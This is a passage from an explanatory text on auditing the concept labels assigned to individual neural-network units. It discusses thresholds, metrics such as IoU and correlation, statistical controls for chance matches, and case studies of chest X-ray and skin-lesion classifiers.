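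*Neurons Speak in Ranges* sets a separate range for each concept, using the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on examples of that concept. This suits a unit that responds to hoods at one level and umbrellas at another. But someone still has to choose how wide to make the range, since a narrow range excludes some examples and a wide one includes activations less specific to the concept.

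Whichever rule she uses, the auditor should write down the threshold, the pass mark and her reasons before she scores any labels. She should then report the results at other thresholds as well. For the unit from the original doorbell example, with 500 hoods in 10,000 pictures, an invented sweep might look like this:

| Pictures on which the unit fires | Of these, hoods | Precision | Recall | IoU | IoU by chance |
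|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 48 | 96% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 400 (chosen in advance) | 300 | 75% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1,500 | 450 | 30% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 490 | 10% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows have nearly the same IoU but describe very different behaviour. At the strictest threshold, the unit is almost always right when it fires but misses most hoods. At the loosest, it fires on half of all visitors, and its score is only about twice what chance would give. The whole table lets a reader judge whether the label holds over a reasonable range of thresholds or only at the one the auditor chose.

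*Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) labels units to analyse AI-generated images, and an appendix plots how its metrics and label accuracy change with the firing threshold. Higher thresholds lowered the metrics but made it easier to tell apart the image generators being compared. The best threshold for comparing two models may therefore differ from the best one for describing a unit.

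If the auditor runs the sweep before choosing a threshold and reports only the best row, each label gets four chances to pass instead of one. If she wants to choose the threshold from the data, she should choose it on one set of pictures and score the label on another. When she shuffles the annotations to see what chance can produce, she should choose the threshold again for each shuffle.

A sweep of single thresholds can still miss a concept at moderate activations, because the strongest activations count as firing at every lower threshold. If only 300 visitors in the umbrella example had umbrellas, the unit would fire on 800 visitors at a threshold of 3, and "hood" would still score higher than "umbrella", 0.63 to 0.38. "Umbrella" would get a perfect score if the auditor looked only at activations between 3 and 5. She should therefore score separate ranges too, as La Rosa and colleagues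 did.

Some recent methods don't use a firing threshold. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, labels each unit with the concept whose examples most reliably activate it more than other inputs do. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) similarly tests a label by checking how well a unit's activations separate generated pictures of the concept from random pictures. These scores avoid the arbitrary choice of a threshold, but they don't solve the umbrella problem. Every hooded visitor activates that unit more than any visitor without a hood does, so "hood" would get a perfect score, even with 2,000 umbrellas causing most of the alerts.

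## Checking the score and counting false firings

The highest-scoring label for a unit can still be wrong. Some scores favour labels that are too broad or too narrow, and the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by chance. Even when the label is correct, the unit's firing is weak evidence of what a picture contains if the unit often fires on other things. An auditor can check for all of these problems, mostly with annotations she already has.

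### Deleting and adding marks

Oikarinen and colleagues start from the six animal pictures mentioned earlier: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". If we treat the unit as the detector, which swaps the paper's names for precision and recall, four candidate labels score as follows:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
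|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision ties "pet" with "animal", and recall ties it with "dog" and "cat". Only IoU picks it out.

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two tests that work for any score and any concept. Each test changes the concept's marks, and a sound score should fall as a result. The missing-labels test deletes each mark with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random pictures until the concept has about twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad.

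The original doorbell unit fired on 400 of 10,000 pictures, including 300 of the 500 with hoods. On average, the tests would change its scores like this:

| Score | Original marks | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 75% | 37.5% | 76% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 31% |
| Accuracy (simple agreement) | 97% | 96.5% | 92% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Precision rises slightly when the marks double, because a few of the random marks land on pictures where the unit fires.

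Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 metrics. They used eight sets of units from image and language models, and also simulated ideal units that match their concept perfectly. They counted how many units' scores fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a metric if the average was above 90% in every test. These are some of the results for real units:

| Metric | Scores that fell, marks deleted | Scores that fell, marks doubled | Passes |
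|---|---:|---:|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

The five metrics that pass are closely related. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to precision multiplied by recall when the marks are yes-or-no and the unit rarely fires. Correlation compares the marks with the activations themselves, so it needs no firing threshold. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages.

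That omission makes cosine similarity risky. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine similarity became much worse at identifying the correct labels, while the other metrics didn't change. A constant shift doesn't matter to the network, because the next layer can cancel it.

Rare concepts are the main reason accuracy and AUC fail. If a concept appears in one picture in 10,000 and half its marks are deleted, a perfect detector disagrees with the marks on only one picture in 20,000, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 99.995%. When the marks supply the ranking, AUC measures how often a picture on which the unit fires ranks above one on which it does not. Doubling the marks for a concept that appears in one picture in 1,000 affects so few of the other pictures that AUC drops by just 0.0008. The version of AUC that ranks pictures by activation has the same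 problem when marks are deleted. However rare the concept is, a perfect detector's IoU falls by half when half the marks are deleted or when the marks are doubled.

IoU passes on average, but it did poorly in the final layer of a scene classifier, where deleting marks lowered the IoU of only 57% of units. A probable cause is a firing threshold that was too strict for the concepts. Suppose a concept has 500 marked pictures and the unit fires on five of them and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.01. If half the marks are deleted and three of the five pictures keep theirs, the IoU rises to 3/252, or 0.012. If only two keep theirs, it falls to 0.008. When a unit fires this rarely, deleting marks is about as likely to raise its IoU as to lower it, so an auditor should report how many times the unit fires as well as its IoU.

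Random deletions may be a crude model of a narrow label, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real subcategories and supercategories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The percentages changed, some of them by a lot, but IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC still scored above 90% in both tests. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

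### Sampling the strongest activations

Marking every picture is expensive, so researchers often score a label on a small sample weighted toward the strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. On this sample, the correlation score fell for only 60% of units when the number of marks doubled, although it had passed both tests easily on the full data.

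If a unit perfectly detects a concept that appears in 1% of pictures, doubling the marks puts false marks on another 1%. The strongly activating pictures contain no false marks, since they all show the concept. The chance that 25 random pictures also contain none is $0.99^{25}$, or 78%, and in that case the score can't fall. In the simulations, the score fell for 22.6% of such units, very close to the predicted 22%.

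An auditor can correct the bias by weighting each random picture by the number of pictures it represents. She would also need more random pictures, because weighting can't recover false marks that the sample doesn't contain.

The human check in the 2017 study had an extreme form of this problem, because raters saw only the most active regions and so judged only precision. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no study with human raters whose metric passes their tests.

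Generated pictures tend to cause the opposite error. A tester who generates pictures of hoods usually compares them with ordinary pictures and treats all the ordinary ones as hoodless, although some show hoods. The marks are therefore incomplete, and the metrics that tolerate missing marks favour labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated pictures and precision on real ones, then combining the two.

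### Units whose function is known

Each unit in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so researchers know its correct label in advance. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the metrics on such units and on others trained to detect a specified concept. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1, and guessing gets close to 0.

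Correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841) and IoU (0.814). Precision alone scored 0.672. Recall alone scored 0.804, only slightly below IoU, even though it fails the missing-labels test. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a large advantage in practice.

Oikarinen and colleagues think IoU does worse than correlation because reducing activations to yes or no discards information, and because one threshold rarely suits every unit. They counted the same share of inputs as active for every unit in a model. Their results for one image classifier support this explanation. IoU scored 0.999 on 1,000 units for single classes, where each class covers 0.1% of the pictures. When they added 400 units for broader categories, which cover very different shares of the pictures, IoU dropped to 0.876. Correlation dropped less, from nearly 1 to 0.940.

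Correlation also helps with the unit from the previous section that responds strongly to hoods and moderately to umbrellas. The label "hood" had a perfect IoU at a high threshold, but its correlation is 0.75, compared with 0.91 for "hood or umbrella". An auditor who tried both labels would see that the broader one fits better.

She should be careful with the comparison, however, because nearly all of it comes from output units, and hidden units may behave differently. Correlation also doesn't measure how often the unit is wrong when it fires. She could use it to choose a label but would still have to report precision and recall at a fixed threshold.

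### Labels from a hierarchy of concepts

A research group at Kansas State University tested neuron labels on new pictures and measured how often the labelled units fired on something else (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*). The group used a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise ten kinds of scene from the ADE20K dataset. They labelled the 64 units of its last hidden layer, 14 of which never fired.

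They propose labels by concept induction, a form of logical search. For each unit, they collect the pictures that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activate it to at most 20%. A program called ECII then looks for a description that fits the first group but not the second. It uses the objects marked in each picture and a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia, which lets it move from a specific class to a more general one. A description can also combine classes, as in "mountain and bushes". Because the search follows explicit rules, an auditor could trace why it chose a label.

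ECII ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of pictures that the description sorts correctly. This is simple agreement calculated on the extreme pictures, so it has the same weakness with unbalanced data. If 10 pictures activate a unit strongly and 990 weakly, a description that fits none of the 1,000 has a coverage of 0.99. Coverage was at least 0.96 for every unit that fired, but many of the labels were bad. "Paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of 87 new pictures of paper towels and jars activated the unit with that label.

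Dalal and colleagues test each label by searching Google Images for it and collecting up to 200 pictures. They run 80% of these through the network and confirm the label if at least 80% of those activate the unit. A note in the paper defines activation here as exceeding 80% of the unit's maximum, but the same figures appear elsewhere under "above 0", so any positive activation seems to have counted.

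This procedure confirmed the labels of 20 of the 50 units that fired. Dalal and colleagues then ran a Mann–Whitney U test on the reserved 20% of the pictures to check whether pictures of the concept ranked higher by activation than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at the 5% significance level. The label "building" failed because its unit fired on 81% of building pictures but also on 73% of the rest.

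A unit can pass this test even if it fires on almost everything, because the test only checks whether pictures matching the label tend to produce higher activations. The unit labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) passed with a p-value below 0.00001, yet it fired on 85% of pictures retrieved for other labels.

The confirmation rule also uses recall alone, so it favours labels that are too narrow. Unit 1, whose confirmed label is "crosswalk", fired on 91% of the reserved crosswalk pictures and 29% of the others. Dalal and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the same unit from lists of the objects in strongly and weakly activating pictures, and the result was "street scene". That label was also confirmed, with rates of 90% and 30%. Crosswalks usually appear in streets, so an auditor would need street pictures without crosswalks to tell which label is right.

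### The best of a thousand concepts

Fresh pictures also expose the chance matches that any large search produces. Suppose a layer has 500 units whose firing is unrelated to any of 1,000 listed concepts. Each unit fires on 50 of 10,000 pictures, and each concept appears in ten. If a unit fires on three of a concept's ten pictures, the IoU is 3/57, or 0.053, which is above the usual pass mark of 0.04. The chance of this is about 1 in 68,000 for any one pairing, but there are 500,000 pairings, so about seven units would get a meaningless label.

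Seven false labels among 500 units matter a lot to an auditor whose finding concerns one unit, though they may not matter to a researcher who compares whole networks. They matter even more if the auditor noticed that unit because its label was alarming.

The best control is to choose the labels on one set of pictures and score them on another. A unit that matched a concept by luck on the first set has only the usual 1 in 68,000 chance of matching it again on the second. The auditor then has to correct only for the number of labels she tests on the new pictures, not for the hundreds of thousands of pairings in the original search.

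She has to allow for labels that pass by luck. If she tests 20 labels at the 5% level, she should expect one to pass even if all of them are wrong. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25%. Two more of the 20 labels ("slope" and "footboard and chain") would then fail, leaving 17.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* applies the same procedure to the SUN2012 dataset, and 29 of its 32 confirmed units passed the Mann–Whitney test. If the 5% threshold were divided by 32, the number of units tested, 26 would pass. The 32 units fired on an average of 91% of the pictures that confirmed them and 89% of the reserved ones, so choosing the best performers inflated the average only slightly. Individual results were less stable, with five units falling below 80% on the reserved pictures.

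Those five labels may still be good, because each had only 20 reserved pictures. The unit labelled "bedroom and duvet" fired on 13 of its 20, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. The crosswalk unit in the ADE20K network fired on 43 of 47, with an interval of about 80% to 97%. An auditor who requires a rate of at least 80% could accept the crosswalk label but would need more pictures to decide on "bedroom and duvet".

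If she has no fresh pictures, she can estimate the effect of chance by shuffling. She gives each picture all the annotations from another picture, so each concept stays as common as before and beds and pillows still appear together in the annotations. Then she repeats the whole search and records the highest score of any unit. After 1,000 shuffles, she can set the pass mark at a level that the highest score reached in only 50 of them. The chance of even one accidental label in the layer is then about 5%. Rare concepts produce the highest scores by chance, so separate pass marks for rare and common concepts may be better.

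None of these controls rules out that a unit labeled "hood" detects shadowed faces, as in the ablation example. Such a unit would score well above the shuffled scores for "hood", including on new pictures from the same cameras.

### How often a unit fires on something else

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, proposed giving every label an error rate, namely the share of pictures without the concept on which the unit fires. The 2026 paper repeats and extends this work. Both give the rate at four firing thresholds, expressed as a share of the unit's maximum activation. These are some of the results for the Google pictures:

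| Label | Fires on the concept (above 0) | Fires on others (above 0) | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crosswalk (unit 1) | 89% | 28% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Buffet (unit 62) | 84% | 33% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation (unit 43) | 96% | 85% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper (unit 54) | 99% | 70% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper (four units at once) | 81% | 13% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0% |

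False firings become much rarer as the threshold rises, but the published table shows how often units fire on pictures of the concept itself only at the lowest threshold. A unit that exceeds 60% of its maximum on 0.8% of pictures without a buffet would be useful if it also did so on half of the pictures with one, but useless if the rate were the same for both. The threshold sweep described in the previous section would give both rates at each threshold.

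Requiring several units to fire together also reduces false firings. Unit 54 alone fires on 70% of pictures without skyscrapers, while all four skyscraper units fire together on only 13%. However, requiring all four misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers.

Dalal and colleagues checked whether the error rates held on 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, after paid workers had added missing annotations. At the 20% threshold, the rate was lower on ADE20K for 28 of 33 labels, so the Google figures were usually conservative. However, the network had been trained on ADE20K, so these pictures resembled its training data. The exceptions were also large. The rate rose from 12.4% to 25.8% for "buffet" and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "crosswalk".

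The statistical evidence for a general decrease is weaker than it looks. Dalal and colleagues ran 132 tests, one for each label at each threshold, and 72 gave a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about seven, so many of the differences are real. But they then ran a combined test on only those 72 results, which they had selected because each showed a difference, so its tiny p-value adds little. In a few of the 72, the rate was higher on ADE20K. The rate for "mountain and bushes", for example, rose from 10.4% to 16.6% at the 20% threshold.

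An error rate also depends on what the pictures without the labelled object show. The Google pictures without buffets mostly showed objects used as labels for other units, such as taps, pillows and roads, so the rate could be very different in ordinary use.

### From error rates to a probability

The 12.4% is the share of buffet-free pictures on which unit 62 fires. Dalal and colleagues mistakenly conclude from it that when the unit exceeds 20% of its maximum, its detection of a buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. The chance that a firing is wrong is 100% minus the label's precision, which depends on how common buffets are, just as it did for hoods in summer.

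Let $t$ be the share of pictures with the concept on which the unit fires, $f$ the share of other pictures on which it fires, and $b$ the concept's base rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the concept is present when the unit fires:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose 1% of pictures show a buffet, or 100 in 10,000. At the lowest threshold, the unit fires on 83.6% of them, or about 84. It also fires on 32.7% of the other 9,900, or about 3,239. A buffet is therefore present in 84 of 3,323 firings, or 2.5%.

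At the 20% threshold, the false firings drop to 12.4% of 9,900, or about 1,225. The published table doesn't give $t$ at this threshold, but even if the unit fired on all 100 buffets, only 100 of about 1,325 firings would be correct, so at least 92% would be wrong. With the error rate from ADE20K, at least 96% would be wrong.

The 12.4% figure would be correct only if buffets appeared in at least 47% of all pictures, which might happen in a test set built around buffets but is unlikely in ordinary use.

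When a unit fires, the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by the ratio $t/f$, so an auditor can use this ratio to judge the unit quickly. At the lowest threshold, the ratio is about 3 for the crosswalk unit, 6 for the four skyscraper units together and 1.1 for the central reservation unit, whose firing is therefore almost uninformative. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures, the ratio has to exceed 99 before a firing is more likely right than wrong. For hoods in the summer, when 50 in 10,000 visitors wear one, it has to exceed 199.

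## Medical image classifiers checked against clinical concepts

In medicine, an auditor often knows beforehand which sign a classifier should respond to and which incidental features might mislead it. For example, a pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier whose training data has a drain in every pneumothorax case. Such a classifier could score well by detecting drains, but it would then miss the condition in untreated patients. Researchers have tried to distinguish signs from incidental features using human annotations of chest X-rays and a model that matches skin images to text.

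### Boxes instead of outlines

In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues applied the 2017 procedure to networks that read chest X-rays. One of their two probe datasets, NIH ChestX-ray8, has rectangular boxes around eight pathologies (signs of disease). The other has pixel outlines of pathologies, parts of the lungs and medical apparatus. Together they cover 14 concepts, compared with Broden's 1,197. Khakzar and colleagues kept the 2017 firing threshold and the pass mark of 0.04. They don't say who drew the boxes, so an auditor would have to find out before calling them expert evidence.

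Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but they include tissue that doesn't show the sign. If a unit fires on exactly the pixels that show the sign, its IoU with the box equals the share of the box that the sign fills. That share is about 0.79 for an ellipse touching all four sides, and far less for a thin diagonal streak.

The more serious problem is that a unit gets credit for firing on anything inside the box. Suppose a pneumothorax fills 30 squares of a 100-square box, and a drain crosses 10 of the others:

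| Where the unit fires | IoU with an outline | IoU with the box |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 squares of the pneumothorax | 10/30 = 0.33 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| 10 squares of the drain | 0/40 = 0 | 10/100 = 0.10 |

If the annotations are boxes, both units pass as pneumothorax detectors. An auditor could tell the units apart by having someone outline the chest drains too, because the second unit would then match "drain" perfectly.

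Khakzar and colleagues also calculate each concept's IoU only on X-rays that show the concept, so they ignore a unit's firing on other patients. This matters for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), since every patient has a heart. Suppose the cardiomegaly box covers 10% of each X-ray that has one, and a unit fires on 0.5% of every X-ray, always on the heart, whatever its size. The unit's IoU is 0.5/10 = 0.05, so it counts as a cardiomegaly detector even though its firing carries no information about whether the heart is enlarged.

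Including the other 850 X-rays would lower the score only to 0.039, because the boxes are much larger than the area where the unit fires. The auditor would learn more by comparing the unit's activations on X-rays of enlarged and normal hearts. She needs no new boxes, because the NIH dataset marks which X-rays are healthy.

*Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis* (2022) extends the 2017 procedure to three-dimensional scans and picks the ten units, out of 512, most correlated with correctly detected fractures. Clinical experts looked at 25 strongly activating examples for each unit and could interpret seven of the ten. But the evidence has a similar gap, because every example showed a fracture and the experts couldn't tell whether the units also fire on healthy vertebrae.

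### Comparing networks

All the networks in the chest X-ray study are DenseNet121s, and they differ in what they learned from. Some learned to recognise pathologies in CheXpert, a large X-ray dataset. Others learned to predict scores for the severity of COVID-19, or only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays. These are the main comparisons:

| Training task | Change in training | Effect on detectors |
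|---|---|---|
| Pathologies | More weight on rare findings | Rose from 65 to 100, with many more for pneumonia |
| COVID-19 severity | Six regional scores instead of one overall score | More detectors |
| COVID-19 severity | Earlier training on CheXpert instead of everyday photographs | More detectors, especially with one overall score |
| Healthy or unhealthy | More weight on the rarer class | Detectors for pneumonia, consolidation and atelectasis appeared |

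Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. The weighting multiplies the penalty for missing a positive case by the ratio of negative to positive cases. If 3 X-rays in a batch of 100 show pneumonia, missing one counts about 32 times as much as it would without the weighting.

Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that the pass mark affects how many detectors a network has, but they think the important result is the comparison between networks, such as a trained network and its untrained starting point. Like the ranking in the 2017 study, such comparisons don't show whether a particular unit's label is correct. They also don't report how much the count varies when the same network is trained again, so it is hard to know how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

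The rise from 65 to 100 detectors came with no improvement in the classifier's AUC or F1, which may be the most useful result for an auditor. The first network apparently diagnosed just as well with far fewer pneumonia detectors, perhaps because it spread the same information over more units. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has failed to learn a disease.

Some of the interpretations are also open to doubt. In the unweighted healthy-or-unhealthy network, most detectors matched cardiomegaly or a related label for the middle of the chest. Khakzar and colleagues infer that an enlarged heart is an easy signal to learn, but detectors that respond to hearts of any size could give the same result. Similarly, the severity networks trained first on CheXpert may have gained their pathology detectors during that earlier training. CheXpert training can't explain all such detectors,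 though, because a network that started from everyday photographs also gained detectors as it learned the six regional scores.

Khakzar and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which units mattered. This method scales a unit's activations up from zero and adds up the effect on the output along the way. In the severe COVID-19 cases they show, the unit that contributed most was labelled "consolidation", which is clinically plausible. They did not test the result by ablation.

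### Searching for units by text

Fourteen concepts leave out most of what could mislead a medical classifier, and having specialists annotate more is expensive. A vision-language model makes it possible to label units without annotating the probe dataset. CLIP, the best-known example, learns from captioned pictures to turn pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the text fits the picture.

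CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, uses CLIP in place of the annotators. It scores how well each probe picture fits each candidate word, then looks for the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. SemanticLens, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead gives each unit a position among the pictures and words:

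1. Collect the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, and crop each to the part responsible.
2. Turn the crops into vectors with the vision-language model and average them. The result, $\vartheta_k$, represents unit $k$.
3. Turn a text description such as "ruler visible" into a vector $t$ with the same model.
4. Measure how much closer the unit is to that description than to a blank one, $t_0$, using cosine similarity:
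$$a_k(t) = \cos(t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(t_0, \vartheta_k)$$

Dreyer and colleagues score a unit against a concept by taking its similarity to the concept's text and subtracting its similarity to a blank text. A unit with a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler visible" and 0.26 to the blank text scores 0.05. For an audit, they list valid concepts and spurious ones, and take each unit's highest score on each list. They also estimate how much each unit contributes to a decision by working backwards from the output. They manually inspect any important unit that matches neither list, which can reveal concepts an auditor didn't think to include.

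Dreyer and colleagues first tried this on classifiers of everyday photographs. They found a unit labelled "palm tree" among those a ResNet uses to recognise oxen, but not among those a VGG-16 uses. In generated pictures without oxen, replacing a savanna background with palm trees raised the "ox" output much more in the ResNet than in the VGG-16. The labels had correctly predicted a difference in behaviour between the two networks, which is stronger evidence than a high similarity score.

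### The skin-lesion audit

For the medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions, using ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up skin pictures. They based their valid concepts mainly on the ABCDE rule, which tells dermatologists to look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and evolution over time. The spurious concepts included hairs, plasters, rulers, ink marks and reddened skin. They wrote more than 100 phrases in all.

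Some of the clinical criteria can't be fully judged from pictures. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded 100 melanoma pictures for asymmetry, border and colour. They did not grade diameter, mostly because the pictures had no scale, or evolution, which a single picture can't show. Dreyer and colleagues used phrases such as "large lesion" and "crusty surface" for these two criteria. A unit labelled "ruler" is also harder to judge than one labelled "plaster", because a ruler isn't a sign of cancer but reading it is a legitimate way to measure a lesion.

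The search found several unwanted units. Unit 272 matched red skin and unit 508 matched blue plasters, and both concepts contributed strongly to the "other" class. Unit 403 matched a measurement scale, which contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer, all with labels for artefacts. In the other, they retrained the network after removing affected pictures from the training data and adding artificial artefacts to the rest at random. Both corrections raised accuracy on pictures without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. This gain is small, about 35 pictures even if all 2,533 test pictures had been melanomas without artefacts.

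They then added artefacts to clean test pictures by pasting in rulers and plasters or tinting the whole picture red. Removing the 40 units only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to these changes. With the red tint, accuracy on non-melanoma pictures still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity.

This result matters most for an auditor, who might have concluded from ordinary accuracy alone that removing the units had fixed the network. The tinting test suggests that most of the network's sensitivity depends on units that the search did not label as artefacts, or on units for which "artefact" is only one of several correct labels. The search correctly indicated that the network responds to artefacts, but it did not find all the units responsible.

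The result for the red tint is also puzzling, because red skin had contributed to the "other" class. A tint should, if anything, have helped the network classify non-melanoma pictures correctly. One possible explanation is that the tint also reddens the lesion, and the list of melanoma signs includes "milky-red globules". Another is that the tint reduces contrast. It mixes 70% of the original picture with 30% of a fixed pink, so two pixels that differed by 100 brightness steps now differ by 70. Repeating the test with a grey tint of the same strength would show how much of the drop is due to redness.

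An auditor may also find a commercial classifier harder to interpret than this one. Dreyer and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty that keeps most activations low, which in their other experiments made units more specific and easier to interpret. An outside auditor has to work with the network as its developer trained it.

### Testing the labels

Replacing annotators with a vision-language model means that someone has to check that model's judgments. Dreyer and colleagues did this for everyday photographs by generating 40 pictures of each candidate label and measuring each unit's response. A label scores 1 if the unit responds more to it than to any other candidate, and 0 if it responds less to it than to any other. For 200 units of an ordinary VGG-16, the average scores with three sets of candidate labels were:

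| Method | Parts of objects (Paco) | Broden | ImageNet classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random labels | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| INVERT, which uses human annotations | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| SemanticLens | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

All three methods do much better than chance, but none is best in every case. SemanticLens does well with parts of objects, probably because it crops the images, but it does worst with Broden and ImageNet labels. SemanticLens also performed better on ResNets, so an auditor would want results for the architecture she is auditing.

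Dreyer and colleagues could not run this test on the skin classifier because they had no image generator for skin lesions. *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, a later paper from their group, examined skin images using sparse autoencoder features from a different network. It used DermLIP, a vision-language model for dermatology, to score how well each image fitted a feature's label, then correlated these scores with the feature's activations. The average correlation for SemanticLens was 0.18 with the dataset's eight diagnoses as candidate labels, and 0.20 with a longer list that included suggestions from GPT 5.2. The best method reached 0.25. For a single feature, a correlation of 0.25 means that the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in activation. DermLIP's own mistakes may have lowered these figures, and no dermatologist checked the labels.

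Labels can be wrong because the pictures that activate a unit most strongly also share traits the unit doesn't respond to. Several methods labeled one skin feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. But similar pictures taken the same way did not activate the feature, and when the researchers took those into account, the label became "longitudinal nail streaks". An auditor who trusted the original label would have reported that the network detects a type of photograph, when it may detect a clinical sign.

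The correction pairs each strongly activating picture, with vector $u$, with a similar picture that activates the unit weakly, with vector $w$. Both vectors have length 1. It then subtracts what they share:

$$v = u - \gamma \, (u \cdot w) \, w$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how much to subtract. Skin pictures look so alike that the average similarity between the two groups was 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction ($\gamma = 1$) leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2}$, or 0.28, so it may also remove most of the useful information. With only the eight diagnoses as candidates, full subtraction had a correlation of 0.12, which was worse than SemanticLens. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 and using the longer list of labels gave the correlation of 0.25. An auditor using this method would have to fix $\gamma$ in advance, as with a firing threshold.

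### Human annotations against embeddings

Neither study establishes all four of the claims from the doorbell example:

| Claim | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Partial support: firing overlaps with human marks, but firing on other patients doesn't count | Weak support: a vision-language model judged the 20 strongest pictures for each unit |
| Deployment | Not tested | Not tested |
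| Use | Suggestive, without ablation | Good evidence that the network responds to artefacts, weak evidence that it does so through the labelled units |
| Absence | Not supported | Not supported |

SemanticLens leads more directly to claims that a network lacks a concept. When no unit in a ResNet matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, Dreyer and colleagues interpreted this as a gap in what the network had learned, which more training data might fill. But several units could encode the breeds together, as with the rotated layers, or the vision-language model might represent the breeds poorly.

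I think text search and human marks work best in sequence. Human marks are few, but another radiologist can look at the same X-ray and disagree with a particular box, while nobody can check a similarity score of 0.05 that way. Text search is faster, since an auditor can try a hundred phrases in an afternoon. She could use it to find suspicious units, then have dermatologists mark the suspected features on new pictures, including many on which the units don't fire, and report the scores from those marks.

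Specialists can also label units directly. In *DeepMiner* (2018), experts viewed the parts of mammograms that activated each unit, and at least one expert could name a medical phenomenon for 45 of 60 units. This method doesn't need a fixed list of concepts but, like the 2017 human check, doesn't measure recall.

Much of the later work uses models to check other models. *MedSAE* (2025) names the features of a chest X-ray model with MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. Two of the top names have detection accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70, but both describe a normal chest X-ray, so they would be of little use to an auditor looking for shortcuts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a language model to judge its concepts.

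In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) took a classifier of ovarian ultrasound images, added a layer that predicts 34 clinical concepts, and based the diagnosis on those concepts alone. Clinical experts evaluated the predictions and what happened when the researchers changed individual concepts. The new layer and diagnosis step make this a different classifier from the original. On one test set its accuracy was 85%, compared with 89% for the original. An auditor who examines the new version learns which concepts it uses, but the deployed classifier may use others.

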